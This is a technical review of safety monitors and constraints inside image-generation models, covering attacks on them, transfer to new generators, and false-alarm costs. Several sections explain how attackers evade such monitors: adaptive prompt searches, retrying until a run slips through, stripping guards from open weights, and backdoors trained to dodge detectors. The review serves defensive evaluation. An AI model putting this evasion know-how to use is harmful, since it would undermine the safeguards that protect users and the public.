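SafeDIG's Blend edit is conservative by design, because its result stays between the activation and a reconstruction, and the system limits the size of every edit. Repel can move the activation further away. Xue and colleagues measure quality mainly with FID and CLIP, which may miss local damage when most of the picture is intact.

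The Unified Visual Safety Regulator, the patch-based defence for FLUX.1, is the defence most similar to patch replacement, but it fills flagged patches with noise instead of copied patches. In Cassano and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, noise did almost as well as copied patches, with an average benchmark score of 89.9% compared with 91.0%. Those scores don't count artefacts, so the two methods still need to be compared on the same unsafe prompts, with people judging the altered pictures.

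## Do these defences hold when someone is trying to defeat them?

Whether these defences hold depends on how strong an attack they are tested against. The easiest test to pass replays a fixed set of disguised prompts that other researchers wrote to attack older models. A harder test searches for new prompts that work on the defended model. The hardest is an adaptive attack on the defence itself, in which the attacker knows which internal signals the monitor or constraint uses and tries to keep them normal. Papers on internal defences rely mostly on replayed prompts, and results from the two harder tests are mixed.

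### Replaying old attacks

An adversarial prompt that works on Stable Diffusion 1.4 may fail on a newer model. *InGuard* tested this on five recent models with two widely used prompt collections, MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell, whose creators had optimised the prompts against earlier models. A vision-language model judged which of the resulting images were pornographic. The last column covers the pornographic prompts in RevGen, the paper's own test set. A vision-language model wrote those prompts by describing real pictures.

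| Undefended model | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | RevGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 11.2% | 50.0% | 64.1% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 2.7% | 44.8% | 51.7% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 25.5% | 60.3% | 76.9% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 1.2% | 52.8% | 30.5% |
| InternVL-U | 4.7% | 44.8% | 47.1% |

Suppose a monitor on FLUX.2-klein flags 950 of 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts. Without the monitor, only about 12 of the 1,000 would have produced a pornographic image, so at least about 938 of the stopped runs were harmless. A constraint that did nothing would have an attack success rate of about 1.2% on the same prompts. Neither score is informative unless the paper also reports how often the undefended model produces unsafe images from those prompts.

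Ring-A-Bell still worked about half the time, so age alone doesn't make a collection useless. However, its prompts produce a narrow range of pictures. *InGuard* estimated the effective number of distinct kinds of image at 12 to 16 for Ring-A-Bell, compared with 36 to 61 for MMA-Diffusion. The Ring-A-Bell sample also seems to have been small, since the percentages for four of the models match 26, 29 or 35 images out of 58.

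Measured attack success also depends on what counts as nudity. When Huang and colleagues ran MMA-Diffusion on the undefended FLUX.1, they counted 39% of the images as nude, far more than *InGuard* found on FLUX.2-klein. The models differ, but Huang and colleagues also counted exposed feet, armpits and bellies, so their figure could include images as ordinary as beach photographs.

Old prompts are more useful for showing that a defence is weak than for showing that it is strong. Huang and colleagues, whose own method is AEGIS, also tested SAeUron, the defence that turns down autoencoder features, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. SAeUron reduced the attack success rate from 45% to 11% on I2P's openly sexual prompts. The reductions were smaller on MMA-Diffusion (73% to 58%), Ring-A-Bell (94% to 64%) and visual synonyms (98% to 70%). A developer who tested only on I2P would have missed this weakness.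 The failures are informative because these prompts produce nudity on the undefended model.

### Searching for prompts that beat the defended model

Cassano and colleagues used UnlearnDiffAtk, a standard automatic attack, to search for short prompt additions that make a removed object reappear. They tested SAeUron and SAEmnesia, each with ordinary steering and with patch replacement, which overwrites the flagged parts of the image instead of adjusting features. The first two numeric columns give unlearning accuracy, and the last is 100% minus the second.

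| Defence | Before attack | After attack | Object recognised after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, steering | 83.7% | 34.2% | 65.8% |
| SAeUron, patch replacement | 84.6% | 28.3% | 71.7% |
| SAEmnesia, steering | 97.6% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| SAEmnesia, patch replacement | 91.1% | 56.2% | 43.8% |

The attack brought the object back in about two thirds or more of the images with SAeUron. SAEmnesia did better but still failed more than 40% of the time. Patch replacement had made the pictures much cleaner in earlier tests, but it made neither system more robust.

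After the attack, SAEmnesia was slightly less accurate with patch replacement than without it, and an operator would care about that final accuracy. Cassano and colleagues describe patch replacement as an improvement because accuracy fell by 34.9 points instead of 40.1, but the fall was smaller because accuracy started lower. Flagging a wider margin around each detected position didn't help either, leaving accuracy at 28.8% for SAeUron and 54.6% for SAEmnesia.

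These failures are stronger evidence than the earlier successes. A high unlearning accuracy may only mean that the pictures are damaged, but when the classifier finds a horse again after an attack, the defence has probably let a recognisable horse through.

The results don't show which part of the defence failed. The added words might have kept the autoencoder's features below the level at which the defence acts, or the features might have reached that level while the model rebuilt the object elsewhere. Recording the features during successful attacks would show which happened. A better detector would help in the first case, and a stronger intervention in the second.

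The test also covers only the objects in UnlearnCanvas, such as horses and dogs, on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Nudity or violence might be easier or harder to bring back. Cassano and colleagues report no attack aimed at the autoencoder. An attacker who also targeted it could presumably do at least as well, so the accuracies after attack are better read as optimistic estimates than as a worst case.

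### Attacks aimed at the guard

AEGIS pushes selected attention heads away from the activation that an openly violent or nude prompt produces. Huang and colleagues tested it against an attacker with full knowledge of the model and the defence. The attack altered part of each prompt's representation to make the selected heads respond less to the unsafe concept while staying close to the original prompt. The researchers varied the weight on each goal.

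As Huang and colleagues put more weight on evasion, the heads responded less, so the attacker learned to avoid the trigger. But the altered prompts also became very different from the originals, and the attack success rate stayed near zero at every setting. Huang and colleagues conclude that the heads are robust components that the model needs to draw unsafe content.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because neither goal directly rewards an unsafe picture. With little weight on evasion, the prompt stays close to the original and AEGIS can act on it as usual. With a lot of weight on evasion, a request for a stabbing could turn into a description of a chef slicing a tomato. The selected heads would then show little activity, and the picture would be safe only because the prompt had changed.

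Running the altered prompts with AEGIS switched off would help to show whether AEGIS was blocking the violent images or the attack's changes had stopped the prompts from producing them. In a stronger attack, an image would also count as a success only if it was unsafe with the defence running.

The near-zero result doesn't necessarily hold on other models either. On FLUX.1, even after Huang and colleagues found the relevant heads again, AEGIS let through 48% of the Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts and 40% of the nudity synonyms, so an attacker would have a good chance of success without adapting the attack.

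The other adaptive test concerns backdoors, where the attacker tampers with the model rather than the prompt. Dynamic Attention Analysis looks for an end-of-text token whose attention map changes unusually slowly. Wang and colleagues modified EvilEdit, one of the five attacks in their study, so that it installed the backdoor without using this token. The modified model's harmless pictures were as good as the clean model's (FID 18.6 versus 19.1), so image quality would not reveal the tampering.

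| | EvilEdit | Adaptive version |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 80% | 56% |
| AUROC, simple detector | 0.786 | 0.743 |
| AUROC, network detector | 0.860 | 0.828 |

The modified backdoor was only slightly harder to detect, but it was much less reliable. The chance that a detector ranks a triggered prompt as less suspicious than a harmless one (one minus AUROC) rose by about a fifth for both detectors, while the attack's success rate fell by 30%. By this rough measure, the attacker would have been better off with the original backdoor. Wang and colleagues calculated AUROC using only triggered prompts that produced the attacker's picture, so detecting a failed attack did not improve a detector's score.

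A more determined attacker might do better, because the modified EvilEdit leaves out one token but doesn't optimise against the detector's score. An attacker who installs a backdoor by training could include the detector in the training. Something similar has already happened to earlier detectors. IBA, the backdoor triggered by unusual word order, adds a training term intended to hide the traces that older backdoors left. At its usual threshold, T2IShield missed nearly all of IBA's triggered prompts.

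An attacker can also simply pick a backdoor that the detector already handles badly, such as BadT2I, which nobody had adapted to evade it.

### Does an unsafe picture have to leave a trace?

The main theoretical argument for internal defences is that an attacker can disguise a prompt's wording but not what the model does with it. Yang and colleagues made this argument for IGD, their detector that examines the model's predicted noise.

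The argument is sound as far as it goes. By the last step the latent decodes to the finished picture, so it must contain whatever makes the picture unsafe, and with a deterministic sampler the outcome is fixed much earlier. But a monitor needs more than the existence of this information. Let $h$ stand for all the internal numbers of a run, $G(h)$ for the picture they lead to, and $f(h)$ for the monitor's score, with a threshold of $\tau$. A monitor that nobody can evade has to satisfy

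$$G(h) \text{ is unsafe} \;\Rightarrow\; f(h) > \tau$$

for every $h$ that an attacker can bring about. The trace argument shows only that some function of $h$ could do this. It doesn't show that the particular $f$ a developer has trained does so.

Suppose a diffusion model has two internal features, A and B, and puts blood in the image whenever A + B reaches 3. Ordinary violent prompts mostly activate A, so a monitor trained on them learns to stop a run when A exceeds 2. It stops a run with A = 3 and B = 0 but misses one with A = 0 and B = 3, although both images would contain blood. The second run's internal state still contains the evidence, and a monitor that checked A + B would detect it.

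Real monitors discard most of the internal state. CSTI, for example, reduces one layer's activations to a single weighted sum, so an attacker has to control only that sum while the rest of the network can still produce the picture. The attacker can influence the activations only through the prompt and the starting noise, so experiments are needed to show how much this helps in practice.

Some evidence suggests that differently worded unsafe prompts activate the same parts of the model. Huang and colleagues selected AEGIS's heads using visual synonyms, yet the most important head for violence responded about as strongly to I2P and Ring-A-Bell prompts as to the synonyms, and only weakly to harmless prompts. When they mixed I2P prompts with harmless ones, the 100 strongest responses from the top five heads all came from unsafe prompts, for both violence and nudity. For randomly chosen heads,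 56 did for violence and 63 for nudity. However, none of these prompts was designed to avoid the heads AEGIS uses.

The features in SAeUron and SAEmnesia detected objects well on ordinary prompts, but attacks that searched for unusual prompts still made the model generate the objects these defences had removed.

A constraint that disables a component the model needs to draw nudity has an advantage over a monitor, because an attacker has to find another way to produce the picture instead of just evading detection. AEGIS has only part of this advantage, because its correction depends on how closely a head's output resembles the anchor.

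Checking later in the run might make a monitor harder to evade. Near the end, the clean-latent estimate is almost the finished picture, so an attacker would have to fool the classifier with an image that people still recognise as unsafe. Such images can fool ordinary image classifiers too, but the attacker has less freedom to alter a recognisable image than an abstract activation at step 5. Checking late also loses most of the computation that an early stop would have saved.

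### What the monitors have faced so far

IGD, Wukong and CSTI have mostly good published results on disguised prompts. Those prompts came from existing attack methods, so the results suggest that the monitors can detect prompts disguised to get past other safeguards. They don't show how the monitors would perform against an attacker who is trying to evade them in particular. The detection rates for FlowGuard and Latent Variable Defense also come from fixed test sets, in which no attacker responds to the detector.

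IGD and Wukong have at least been tested by outside researchers, in Li and colleagues' comparison with CSTI, but that test did not use an adaptive attack either.

An adaptive test of these monitors would need to reward attacks that both produce an unsafe picture and keep the monitor's score below the stopping threshold. Its results should include how often the same prompts produce unsafe pictures with the monitor off. It should also keep the false-positive rate fixed, because a monitor can resist almost any attack by stopping nearly every generation.

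An attacker needs none of this knowledge to try the same request repeatedly. If a monitor catches 95% of the unsafe runs from a prompt, and its errors on different random starts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 unsafe runs gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

A real monitor's errors are unlikely to be independent. It will probably catch some prompts every time and often miss others, and a persistent user will discover which ones get through. A service can respond by counting how many of an account's runs the monitor stops, a protection that a published true-positive rate doesn't measure.

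Keeping the monitor secret also helps, but perhaps less than an operator would hope. The Ring-A-Bell results in *InGuard* show that prompts optimised on old versions of Stable Diffusion can work on models with quite different designs. An attacker could likewise build a similar monitor, find prompts that evade it and try them on the real service. These experiments do not show how often prompts that evade one monitor also evade another.

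### When the attacker runs the model

Everything so far assumes that the attacker can't remove the defence, which isn't true for models with open weights. Monitors and constraints are extra code around the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish between models that users reach through a company's interface and copies that users run themselves. They study offensive words that appear inside generated pictures, and they exclude Safe Latent Diffusion from their comparison because it protects only the first kind of model. Users running a local copy can turn it off, and they can skip a prompt-rewriting step just as easily. Kumar and colleagues therefore retrain only the layers that draw text, so that the protection is in the weights of every copy of the model.

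A user can undo weight edits by training the model again or downloading an add-on that restores what the developer removed. Azam and colleagues give this as a central reason to control attention during generation instead. They claim their method, Introspective Attention Modulation, is intrinsically robust. Their main test used FLUX.1-dev with an add-on for explicit images.

After fine-tuning, the method kept some of its effect but still failed on about 70% of disguised requests, which is too many to reassure an operator. It outperformed MCE, the best method that modifies the model, by 7.6 percentage points on I2P but only 2 on SneakyPrompts.

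The lead was larger on MMA-Diffusion, where Azam and colleagues report a "nudity removal rate" of 76.5%, compared with 59.5% for MCE. The undefended model scored 45.9% even though it removes nothing, so the measure evidently also counts prompts that never produced nudity.

The add-on's creators also had no reason to work around this defence. A harder test would be to train an add-on while the defence was running, so that the model could learn to draw explicit images with attention patterns that the defence classifies as safe. Azam and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work, but acknowledge that an attacker might reverse-engineer the attention patterns the method detects and exploit its classifier's mistakes.

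Even a much stronger result would matter only where users can't remove the attention control. Someone who loads an explicit add-on at home can leave the control out. The method could help a hosting service that lets customers upload add-ons but runs the generation code itself, though such a service could also inspect or test the add-ons before accepting them.

Azam and colleagues state that their method assumes trusted operation, and warn that someone who compromised it could bias the images towards unsafe content or excessive censorship. Steering in general carries this risk, because reversing the sign of a vector that pushes activations away from nudity makes it push them towards nudity. An operator therefore has to protect the guard's code and settings as well as the model.

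These defences are more likely to hold when the person running the model wants them in place, such as a user checking a downloaded model for a backdoor or a company trying to avoid reproducing copyrighted photographs. However, an attacker who planted a backdoor has already had full access to the weights and may have chosen the trigger to evade published detectors.

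## Do they carry over to new models, new harms, image editing and video?

A defence can also fail without an attacker, because the operator has switched to a new generator. Most published results on several generators come from defences that researchers refitted to each one. These results show that a way of building a detector carries over, but not that a detector built for one generator will work on another.

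### The same test on five generators

In October 2026, Li and colleagues compared their detector, CSTI, with IGD and Wukong on three U-Nets and two diffusion transformers. They used six collections of nudity prompts and two of violence prompts, and gave the two harms equal weight. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts each detector caught at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Generator | Design | CSTI | IGD | Wukong |
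|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | U-Net | 95% | 91% | 84% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | U-Net | 95% | 87% | 87% |
| SDXL | U-Net | 95% | 84% | 80% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Transformer | 92% | 76% | 78% |
| Z-Image | Transformer | 96% | 80% | 76% |

CSTI's results hardly change, while both rivals do worse on the transformers. But Li and colleagues ran the test themselves and had to adapt the rival methods to architectures they weren't designed for, so a weak score on Z-Image may reflect the adaptation as much as the original idea. They also trained a separate CSTI detector for each generator and each harm, ten in all, so the results don't show that a detector trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 would work on Z-Image.

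CSTI may have had another advantage. Its scores in the layer comparison match those in the main test, so both seem to use the same prompts. If Li and colleagues used that comparison to choose each generator's layer, CSTI's results are somewhat optimistic.

The averages also obscure large differences between models on individual datasets. On the MMA-Diffusion collection of disguised prompts, IGD caught 94% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 37% on Z-Image, while Wukong's detection rate rose from 85% to 96%. IGD's misses may matter less than the drop suggests, because *InGuard* found that few MMA-Diffusion prompts produce pornography on Z-Image-Turbo, a faster relative of Z-Image.

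### What changes from one generator to the next

The most basic obstacle to moving a detector to a new model is that latents differ between models. A 512×512 picture in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a latent of 16,384 values, and IGD's classifier takes exactly that many inputs. SDXL makes 1024×1024 pictures with the same compression, which gives 65,536 values. Stable Diffusion 3.5 stores 16 numbers in each cell instead of four, giving 262,144. Even when two latents have the same shape, the same number can stand for a different colour or texture, because each generator's developers trained their own compression network. These differences affect every detector that reads latents, or predictions with the same shape as the latent, including IGD, FlowGuard, InGuard's detector and Latent Variable Defense.

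IGD faces a further mismatch on flow-matching models, which predict a velocity and not the noise. In the notation used earlier, the noise can still be recovered:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{noise}} = x_t - t\,\hat{v}$$

The result has the right meaning, but its errors may differ in pattern from those IGD was trained on, so the classifier would probably need retraining anyway.

Wukong, Detect-and-Guide, SafeCtrl and SAeUron all use a U-Net's cross-attention layers, which many diffusion transformers lack. Yang and colleagues, who developed the Unified Visual Safety Regulator (UVR), report that defences based on cross-attention generalise poorly to these models. The prompt's embeddings stay fixed while a U-Net generates an image, whereas FLUX.1 processes words and image patches in a shared sequence where they update each other, so the token for "blood" gradually takes in information from the picture.

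The shared sequence also changes the scale of the attention weights. Suppose a patch in a U-Net gives 60% of its attention to "blood" and the rest to other words. If a patch in a transformer gives 90% of its attention to other patches and splits the remaining 10% among the words in the same proportions, "blood" gets only 6%. Its weight would never reach a threshold chosen for the U-Net.

Transformers without separate cross-attention layers may still contain the information a defence needs. Li and colleagues turned the attention map from Detect-and-Guide into a detector and adapted it to all five generators. It caught 43% to 54% of unsafe prompts on the U-Nets and 55% to 60% on the transformers, so it was a poor detector on all of them but no worse on the transformers.

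Developers train some fast generators to reproduce the effect of classifier-free guidance in a single run per step, without a second run on an empty prompt. CSTI needs that second run, as does the signal for memorised images that Wen and colleagues measure. An operator could add the run at the steps where the monitor needs it, but a model trained this way may not respond to an empty prompt as an ordinary model does. This is an inference from how the methods work, since Li and colleagues tested CSTI only with guidance switched on. A constraint may still work on such a model. Safe Latent Diffusion also uses an unprompted prediction, yet it prevented most of the nude images from I2P's sexual prompts on FLUX.1-dev, which has guidance built in.

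Fast models also take fewer steps. Latent Variable Defense's rule requires 12 unsafe outputs in the first 20 steps, so it can't work on a model that finishes in nine. CSTI reads steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50. These would correspond to roughly steps 1, 2 and 3 of nine, where nobody has reported whether it works. A constraint would have fewer chances to correct the picture, so each correction would have to be larger. These are also inferences, but InGuard provides direct evidence that a monitor can work with fewer steps. Its detector ran on models that take 9 to 20 steps, with a single check near the halfway point, and was already informative at the first step.

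### One detector for nine generators

FlowGuard comes closest to a detector that carries over unchanged. Yang and colleagues trained its single image classifier on previews from five generators (FLUX.1, FLUX.2, PixArt, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3), then froze it and tested it on four others. Each new generator needed only its own linear decoder, which can be fitted without safety labels.

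At step 20 of 50, the F1 score was between 0.86 and 0.90 on the familiar generators and between 0.74 and 0.88 on the unfamiliar ones. The last column of this table is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Unfamiliar generator | F1 | Unsafe images caught | Safe images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0.88 | 87% | 28% |
| Z-Image | 0.87 | 85% | 8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.74 | 65% | 8% |
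| SDXL | 0.74 | 66% | 16% |

The result for Z-Image is good evidence of transfer. FlowGuard's F1 score is highest on Qwen-Image, but 496 of the 696 test images for that model were unsafe, so flagging every image would have scored 0.83. At this threshold, FlowGuard would block more than a quarter of the harmless Qwen-Image pictures in such a test.

Training on a closely related model did not guarantee success either. FlowGuard caught 88% of unsafe images from Stable Diffusion 3, which it had trained on, but only 65% from Stable Diffusion 3.5. This may be because FlowGuard's scores run higher on some generators than on others, while Yang and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5 for all of them. If so, an operator could recover part of the loss by using a few hundred harmless runs to set a new cut-off for each generator.

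Yang and colleagues suggest that the low-pass filter helps with transfer because it removes noise patterns specific to each model. The prompts for all nine generators come from the same dataset, so the test covers new generators but not new kinds of request.

### What must a developer refit?

The work depends on whether the generator or the harm is new. Entries marked with an asterisk are inferred from the design.

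| System | For a new generator | For a new harm |
|---|---|---|
| FlowGuard | A linear decoder | The shared classifier, with new labelled images* |
| CSTI | The layer, every detector and the calibration scores | One detector per generator |
| InGuard | The prompt classifier, the latent detector, thresholds and correction strengths | New labels, concept phrases and classifier outputs* |
| AEGIS | The search for attention heads | An anchor phrase and another search |
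| SafeDIG | The choice of location and the whole autoencoder* | The decoder, and possibly the location |

InGuard needs the most preparation. Its prompt classifier reads embeddings from the generator's own text encoder, and its latent detector has to accept that generator's latents. The Alibaba team fine-tuned the detector on up to 50,000 samples, each of which required a full generation run. At the published speeds, 50,000 runs would take about three days on one graphics processor for Z-Image-Turbo and about 16 days for HunyuanImage-2.1. A developer can manage with fewer samples, since the detector's average F1 score on Z-Image-Turbo was 90.2% with 5,000 and 92.9% with the full set.

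InGuard's results varied between models even after refitting. Its detector's average F1 score was 87.7% on FLUX.2-klein. The model's latents probably did not limit this score, because a filter on the finished images scored only 88.0%. InGuard also adjusts the embeddings of risky prompts, and the results of this step varied much more. Among flagged prompts that had originally produced unsafe images, the adjustment led to a safe image for 68% on FLUX.2-klein but only 30% on HunyuanImage-2.1.

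Refitting a defence to a new model can also change which prompts it allows. InGuard grades prompts for gore from 0 to 5, and a stabbing described without blood is level 2. On Qwen-Image and InternVL-U, it blocks prompts at level 2 and above, while on Z-Image-Turbo it blocks only level 5 and tries to adjust the rest. A company that offers several generators could therefore refuse a battle scene on one and draw a milder version on another.

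For AEGIS, a new search does not guarantee the old level of protection, as its much weaker results on FLUX.1 showed.

### Harms other than nudity and violence

Most of the tests described so far cover nudity, violence or both. Nudity is convenient to study because NudeNet can count exposed body parts automatically. Xue and colleagues provide some of the broadest evidence on other harms, reporting SafeDIG's results separately for each of I2P's seven categories. The table shows the share of images that an automatic classifier flagged, without and with the defence.

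| Prompt category | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 29.0% → 13.5% | 48.4% → 28.2% |
| Hate | 25.8% → 17.5% | 57.4% → 33.9% |
| Harassment | 21.2% → 11.5% | 46.3% → 25.5% |
| Illegal activity | 22.6% → 10.0% | 43.4% → 22.7% |
| Violence | 23.7% → 9.6% | 49.3% → 27.2% |

On FLUX.1-dev, flagged images fell by about a third for hate prompts and by roughly half or more for the other categories. A user who kept retrying hate prompts would notice little difference, because 51% of them still produced at least one flagged image in ten attempts, down from 57%.

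These figures measure hate less well than the label suggests, because neither of the classifiers used to produce them, NudeNet and Q16, checks specifically for hate. A detector can learn to recognise a swastika, but a cartoon that mocks an ethnic group may contain nothing that looks inappropriate to someone who doesn't know the stereotype, so the classifiers could miss it both before and after the intervention.

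SafeDIG gave little protection against sexual content, the category left out of its original training, until its developers supplied examples of it. In FLUX.1-dev's double-stream blocks, the autoencoder without further training left 16.2% of images from the sexual prompts unsafe, compared with 16.5% for no defence. Retraining its decoder on a few examples reduced this to 11.8%, and the rate across all seven categories fell from 24.3% to 18.9%.

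In the later, single-stream blocks, the same retraining slightly reduced unsafe sexual images but raised the overall rate from 21.8% to 24.4%. Adapting a defence to a new harm can therefore weaken its protection against old ones. When Xue and colleagues repeated the experiment with violence as the new harm, the double-stream blocks were again the most reliable place to intervene, and the single-stream blocks did worse than before.

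### Characters and their lookalikes

Protected characters are a different problem because the picture is objectionable only for who it shows. *InGuard* covers Snow White, Doraemon, the Minions, Elsa and SpongeBob. Its prompt classifier flagged over 99% of the prompts that produced one of these characters. Its latent detector also has an output for characters, but the published score is an average over characters, pornography and gore.

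*InGuard*'s test set includes harmless requests that a detector might wrongly block. Some name other copyrighted characters, such as Luffy, or companions, such as SpongeBob's friend Patrick Star. Others describe a lookalike, such as "a round blue robot animal without ears", which resembles Doraemon. *InGuard* does not give a separate false-positive rate for lookalikes, so it's unclear how well the detector distinguishes them from the real characters.

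The labels are also narrow. An image counts as Elsa only if it closely matches her classic appearance, and the wrong hairstyle is enough for it to be labelled safe. A detector trained on such labels will tend to let through many pictures that a rights holder might object to.

The approach works for a short list of characters, but adding a sixth would mean collecting examples and retraining. The prompt classifier can also name only one character per request, even when a scene contains several. Signals for memorised training images can't make up for these limits, because an image of SpongeBob in a new scene need not match any particular training image.

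### Harms that depend on context or identity

A nude picture of a real person who never agreed to it may be a serious violation, while a similar picture of an imaginary person may be acceptable on an adult service. The generator's activations can show that a figure is nude and perhaps that it resembles a celebrity, but they contain no record of consent. To recognise a private individual, a monitor would need something to compare the face with, and the decision would still depend on facts outside the model.

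FlowGuard's labelling instructions list humiliation, hate and privacy violations as reasons to label an image unsafe. But the labelling model received only the image, and the detector gives a single safe-or-unsafe score covering every category, so the detector's results don't show whether it can recognise any of these three harms. *InGuard* leaves hate and privacy to future work.

Missing context also causes false alarms. A wound may be gratuitous in a horror picture but necessary in a first-aid manual, and the two pictures can produce nearly the same activations. An operator would have to supply the context, for instance by setting different thresholds for medical users.

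### Editing a reference image

In image editing, unsafe content can come from the picture the user supplies, even when the instruction is harmless. Yang and colleagues give the example of a user who supplies a nude image and asks for a necklace. A defence that removes "nude" from the prompt doesn't help, because the prompt never contained the word, and the nudity carries over from the reference image.

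UVR avoids this by checking the patches of the new picture, wherever their content came from. Its stored examples of unsafe patches come from ordinary text-to-image runs, and the same kind of comparison works for editing with FLUX.1 Kontext. This is evidence that the defence transfers between tasks, although the two models are closely related. Protection was weaker for editing, with a reported erasure rate of 77%. Compared with the undefended model, UVR reduced unsafe edits by 74% for reference images made from I2P prompts and by 62% for those made from evasive prompts.

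Those tests began with pictures that were already unsafe. An operator could stop many such requests more simply by running an ordinary image filter on the reference picture before editing starts. The filter would not help when someone uploads a photograph of a clothed person and asks the model to undress them, because only the instruction is unsafe. UVR might catch the nudity as it forms, but the published counts for unsafe references don't measure this case.

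Monitors will probably differ in how well they handle image editing. CSTI uses only the difference between the prompted and unprompted runs. If both runs receive the same reference image, much of the image's contribution will cancel out, leaving mostly the effect of the instruction. In the necklace example, CSTI could detect little more than a necklace. FlowGuard and InGuard's latent detector should do better because they classify the emerging picture, wherever its content came from. These predictions are based on the monitors' designs, not on tests.

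### Video

There is even less evidence on video. Latent Variable Defense worked on all three video generators that Pang and colleagues tried, but they had to train new classifiers for each. All three are U-Nets, while many newer video generators are diffusion transformers, so the obstacles described above for still images also apply to video.

An image monitor could in principle check a video frame by frame. FlowGuard would first need a new linear decoder, which for many video models would have to separate several frames that the latent compresses together. Such a monitor might recognise a nude figure, which is visible in a single frame, but it would be less reliable for harms that depend on movement. For example, a chef holding a knife beside a colleague looks harmless in each frame, and only the order of the frames shows whether the chef is passing the knife or attacking with it. Pang and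 colleagues' classifiers examine the clip as a whole, so they could learn this difference with enough violent training examples.

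## What do they cost, and who uses them?

Suppose an image service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are unsafe, and runs a monitor with a 95% true-positive rate and a 5% false-positive rate. The monitor stops 950 unsafe requests but also 49,950 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the requests it stops are unsafe. For a service like this, false alarms are probably a bigger drawback than the extra computation or the work of keeping the monitor up to date.

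### False alarms among a million requests

The share of stops that are correct depends heavily on how many requests are unsafe, even though the monitor in this table has the same error rates in every row.

| Share of requests that are unsafe | Unsafe runs stopped | Harmless runs stopped | Share of stops that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
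| 10% | 95,000 | 45,000 | 68% |
| 50% | 475,000 | 25,000 | 95% |

Researchers often test monitors on collections with a much higher share of unsafe images than a public service would handle, which makes precision (the share of stops that are correct) look far better than it would on that service. When Yang and colleagues tested FlowGuard on 200 safe and 200 unsafe images from Stable Diffusion 3, its precision at step 20 was 92%. With the same error rates and one unsafe request in 1,000, its precision would be about 1%.

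At that mix, a monitor that catches 95% of unsafe requests would need a false-positive rate just under 0.1% for half the requests it stops to be unsafe. The usual tests are too small to measure a rate that low. Li and colleagues used 300 harmless prompts to set the 5% threshold in their main comparison, so a single false alarm there is 0.33%.

A second check can help or hurt, depending on how the operator combines it with the first. Suppose both checks have the same error rates, their mistakes are independent, and the service refuses a request only if both flag it. The service then refuses about 900 unsafe requests and 2,500 harmless ones, so about 27% of refusals are correct. However, nearly 100 unsafe requests get through, compared with 50 when there is only one check.

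It is optimistic to assume that the two checks make independent errors, because both may flag a chef covered in tomato juice as gore. If the second check confirms half of the first one's false alarms, only 3.5% of refusals are correct. If the second check is a filter for finished images, the operator also has to complete every flagged run, which loses the computation that stopping early would have saved.

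If an operator instead refuses a request when either check flags it, the two checks together catch about 998 of the 1,000 unsafe requests but also stop about 97,400 harmless ones. Systems that screen the prompt first and the latent later, such as InGuard, refuse requests this way, so each stage needs a low false-positive rate.

### Harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones

False alarms should be more common on prompts near the boundary between safe and unsafe. Li and colleagues tested seven detectors on 1,600 such prompts from OVERT, a benchmark of harmless requests that image services might wrongly refuse. The table shows the share of these prompts that each detector flagged.

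| Detector | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| CSTI | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| Detect-and-Guide's detector | 7.8% | 8.1% |
| IGD | 15.8% | 16.2% |
| Latent Guard | 16.4% | 14.2% |
| Wukong | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| GuardT2I | 32.5% | 26.1% |
| General text classifier | 38.4% | 38.4% |

Reading the model's internal state seems to reduce false alarms on harmless prompts, but it doesn't guarantee a low rate. Latent Guard, which examines only the prompt, did about as well as IGD and better than Wukong. CSTI and Detect-and-Guide's detector did best, and they differed by about two prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5. However, Detect-and-Guide's detector caught only about half of the unsafe prompts in the main comparison, and a detector that misses that many can more easily avoid flagging harmless ones.

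The test was also easier than a first encounter with near-boundary prompts, because Li and colleagues adapted the trainable detectors using 200 other samples from OVERT. They used the remaining detectors in their best released configurations. The results therefore suggest what an operator could achieve after collecting similar examples, and probably understate how often a detector would raise false alarms without this adaptation.

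Li and colleagues don't report how many unsafe prompts the adapted detectors still caught, which matters because a detector can reduce false alarms by flagging fewer prompts overall. Even at CSTI's 8.3% false-alarm rate, a horror illustrator who submitted 20 harmless near-boundary prompts to Stable Diffusion 3.5 could expect one or two refusals.

### Refusals and altered pictures

*InGuard* uses a broader measure called benign disturbance. It covers only requests where the prompt and the picture generated without the defence are both safe. A request counts as disturbed if the system stops it, or if the picture matched the prompt without the defence but doesn't with it.

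InGuard disturbed between 2.6% and 4.5% of these requests, depending on the generator. A conventional pair of filters, one for prompts and one for finished images, disturbed between 9.3% and 10.6%. The two systems were about equally safe, so InGuard's lower rate is a real advantage at the settings tested. Even at 2.6%, the service in the opening example would refuse or alter about 26,000 harmless requests, though the number could be lower if its users write fewer near-boundary prompts than the test set contains.

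The comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from reading the model's internal state, because the two systems also use different blocking thresholds. On a 0-to-5 pornography scale, the conventional prompt filter blocks levels 3 and above, while InGuard blocks only level 5 and tries to adjust the embeddings for levels 3 and 4. InGuard is also more lenient about gore on three of the five generators. On the other two, Qwen-Image and InternVL-U, both systems block gore from level 2, and InGuard still disturbed fewer than half as many requests. Different gore thresholds therefore can't explain the whole advantage, but different pornography thresholds may explain some of it.

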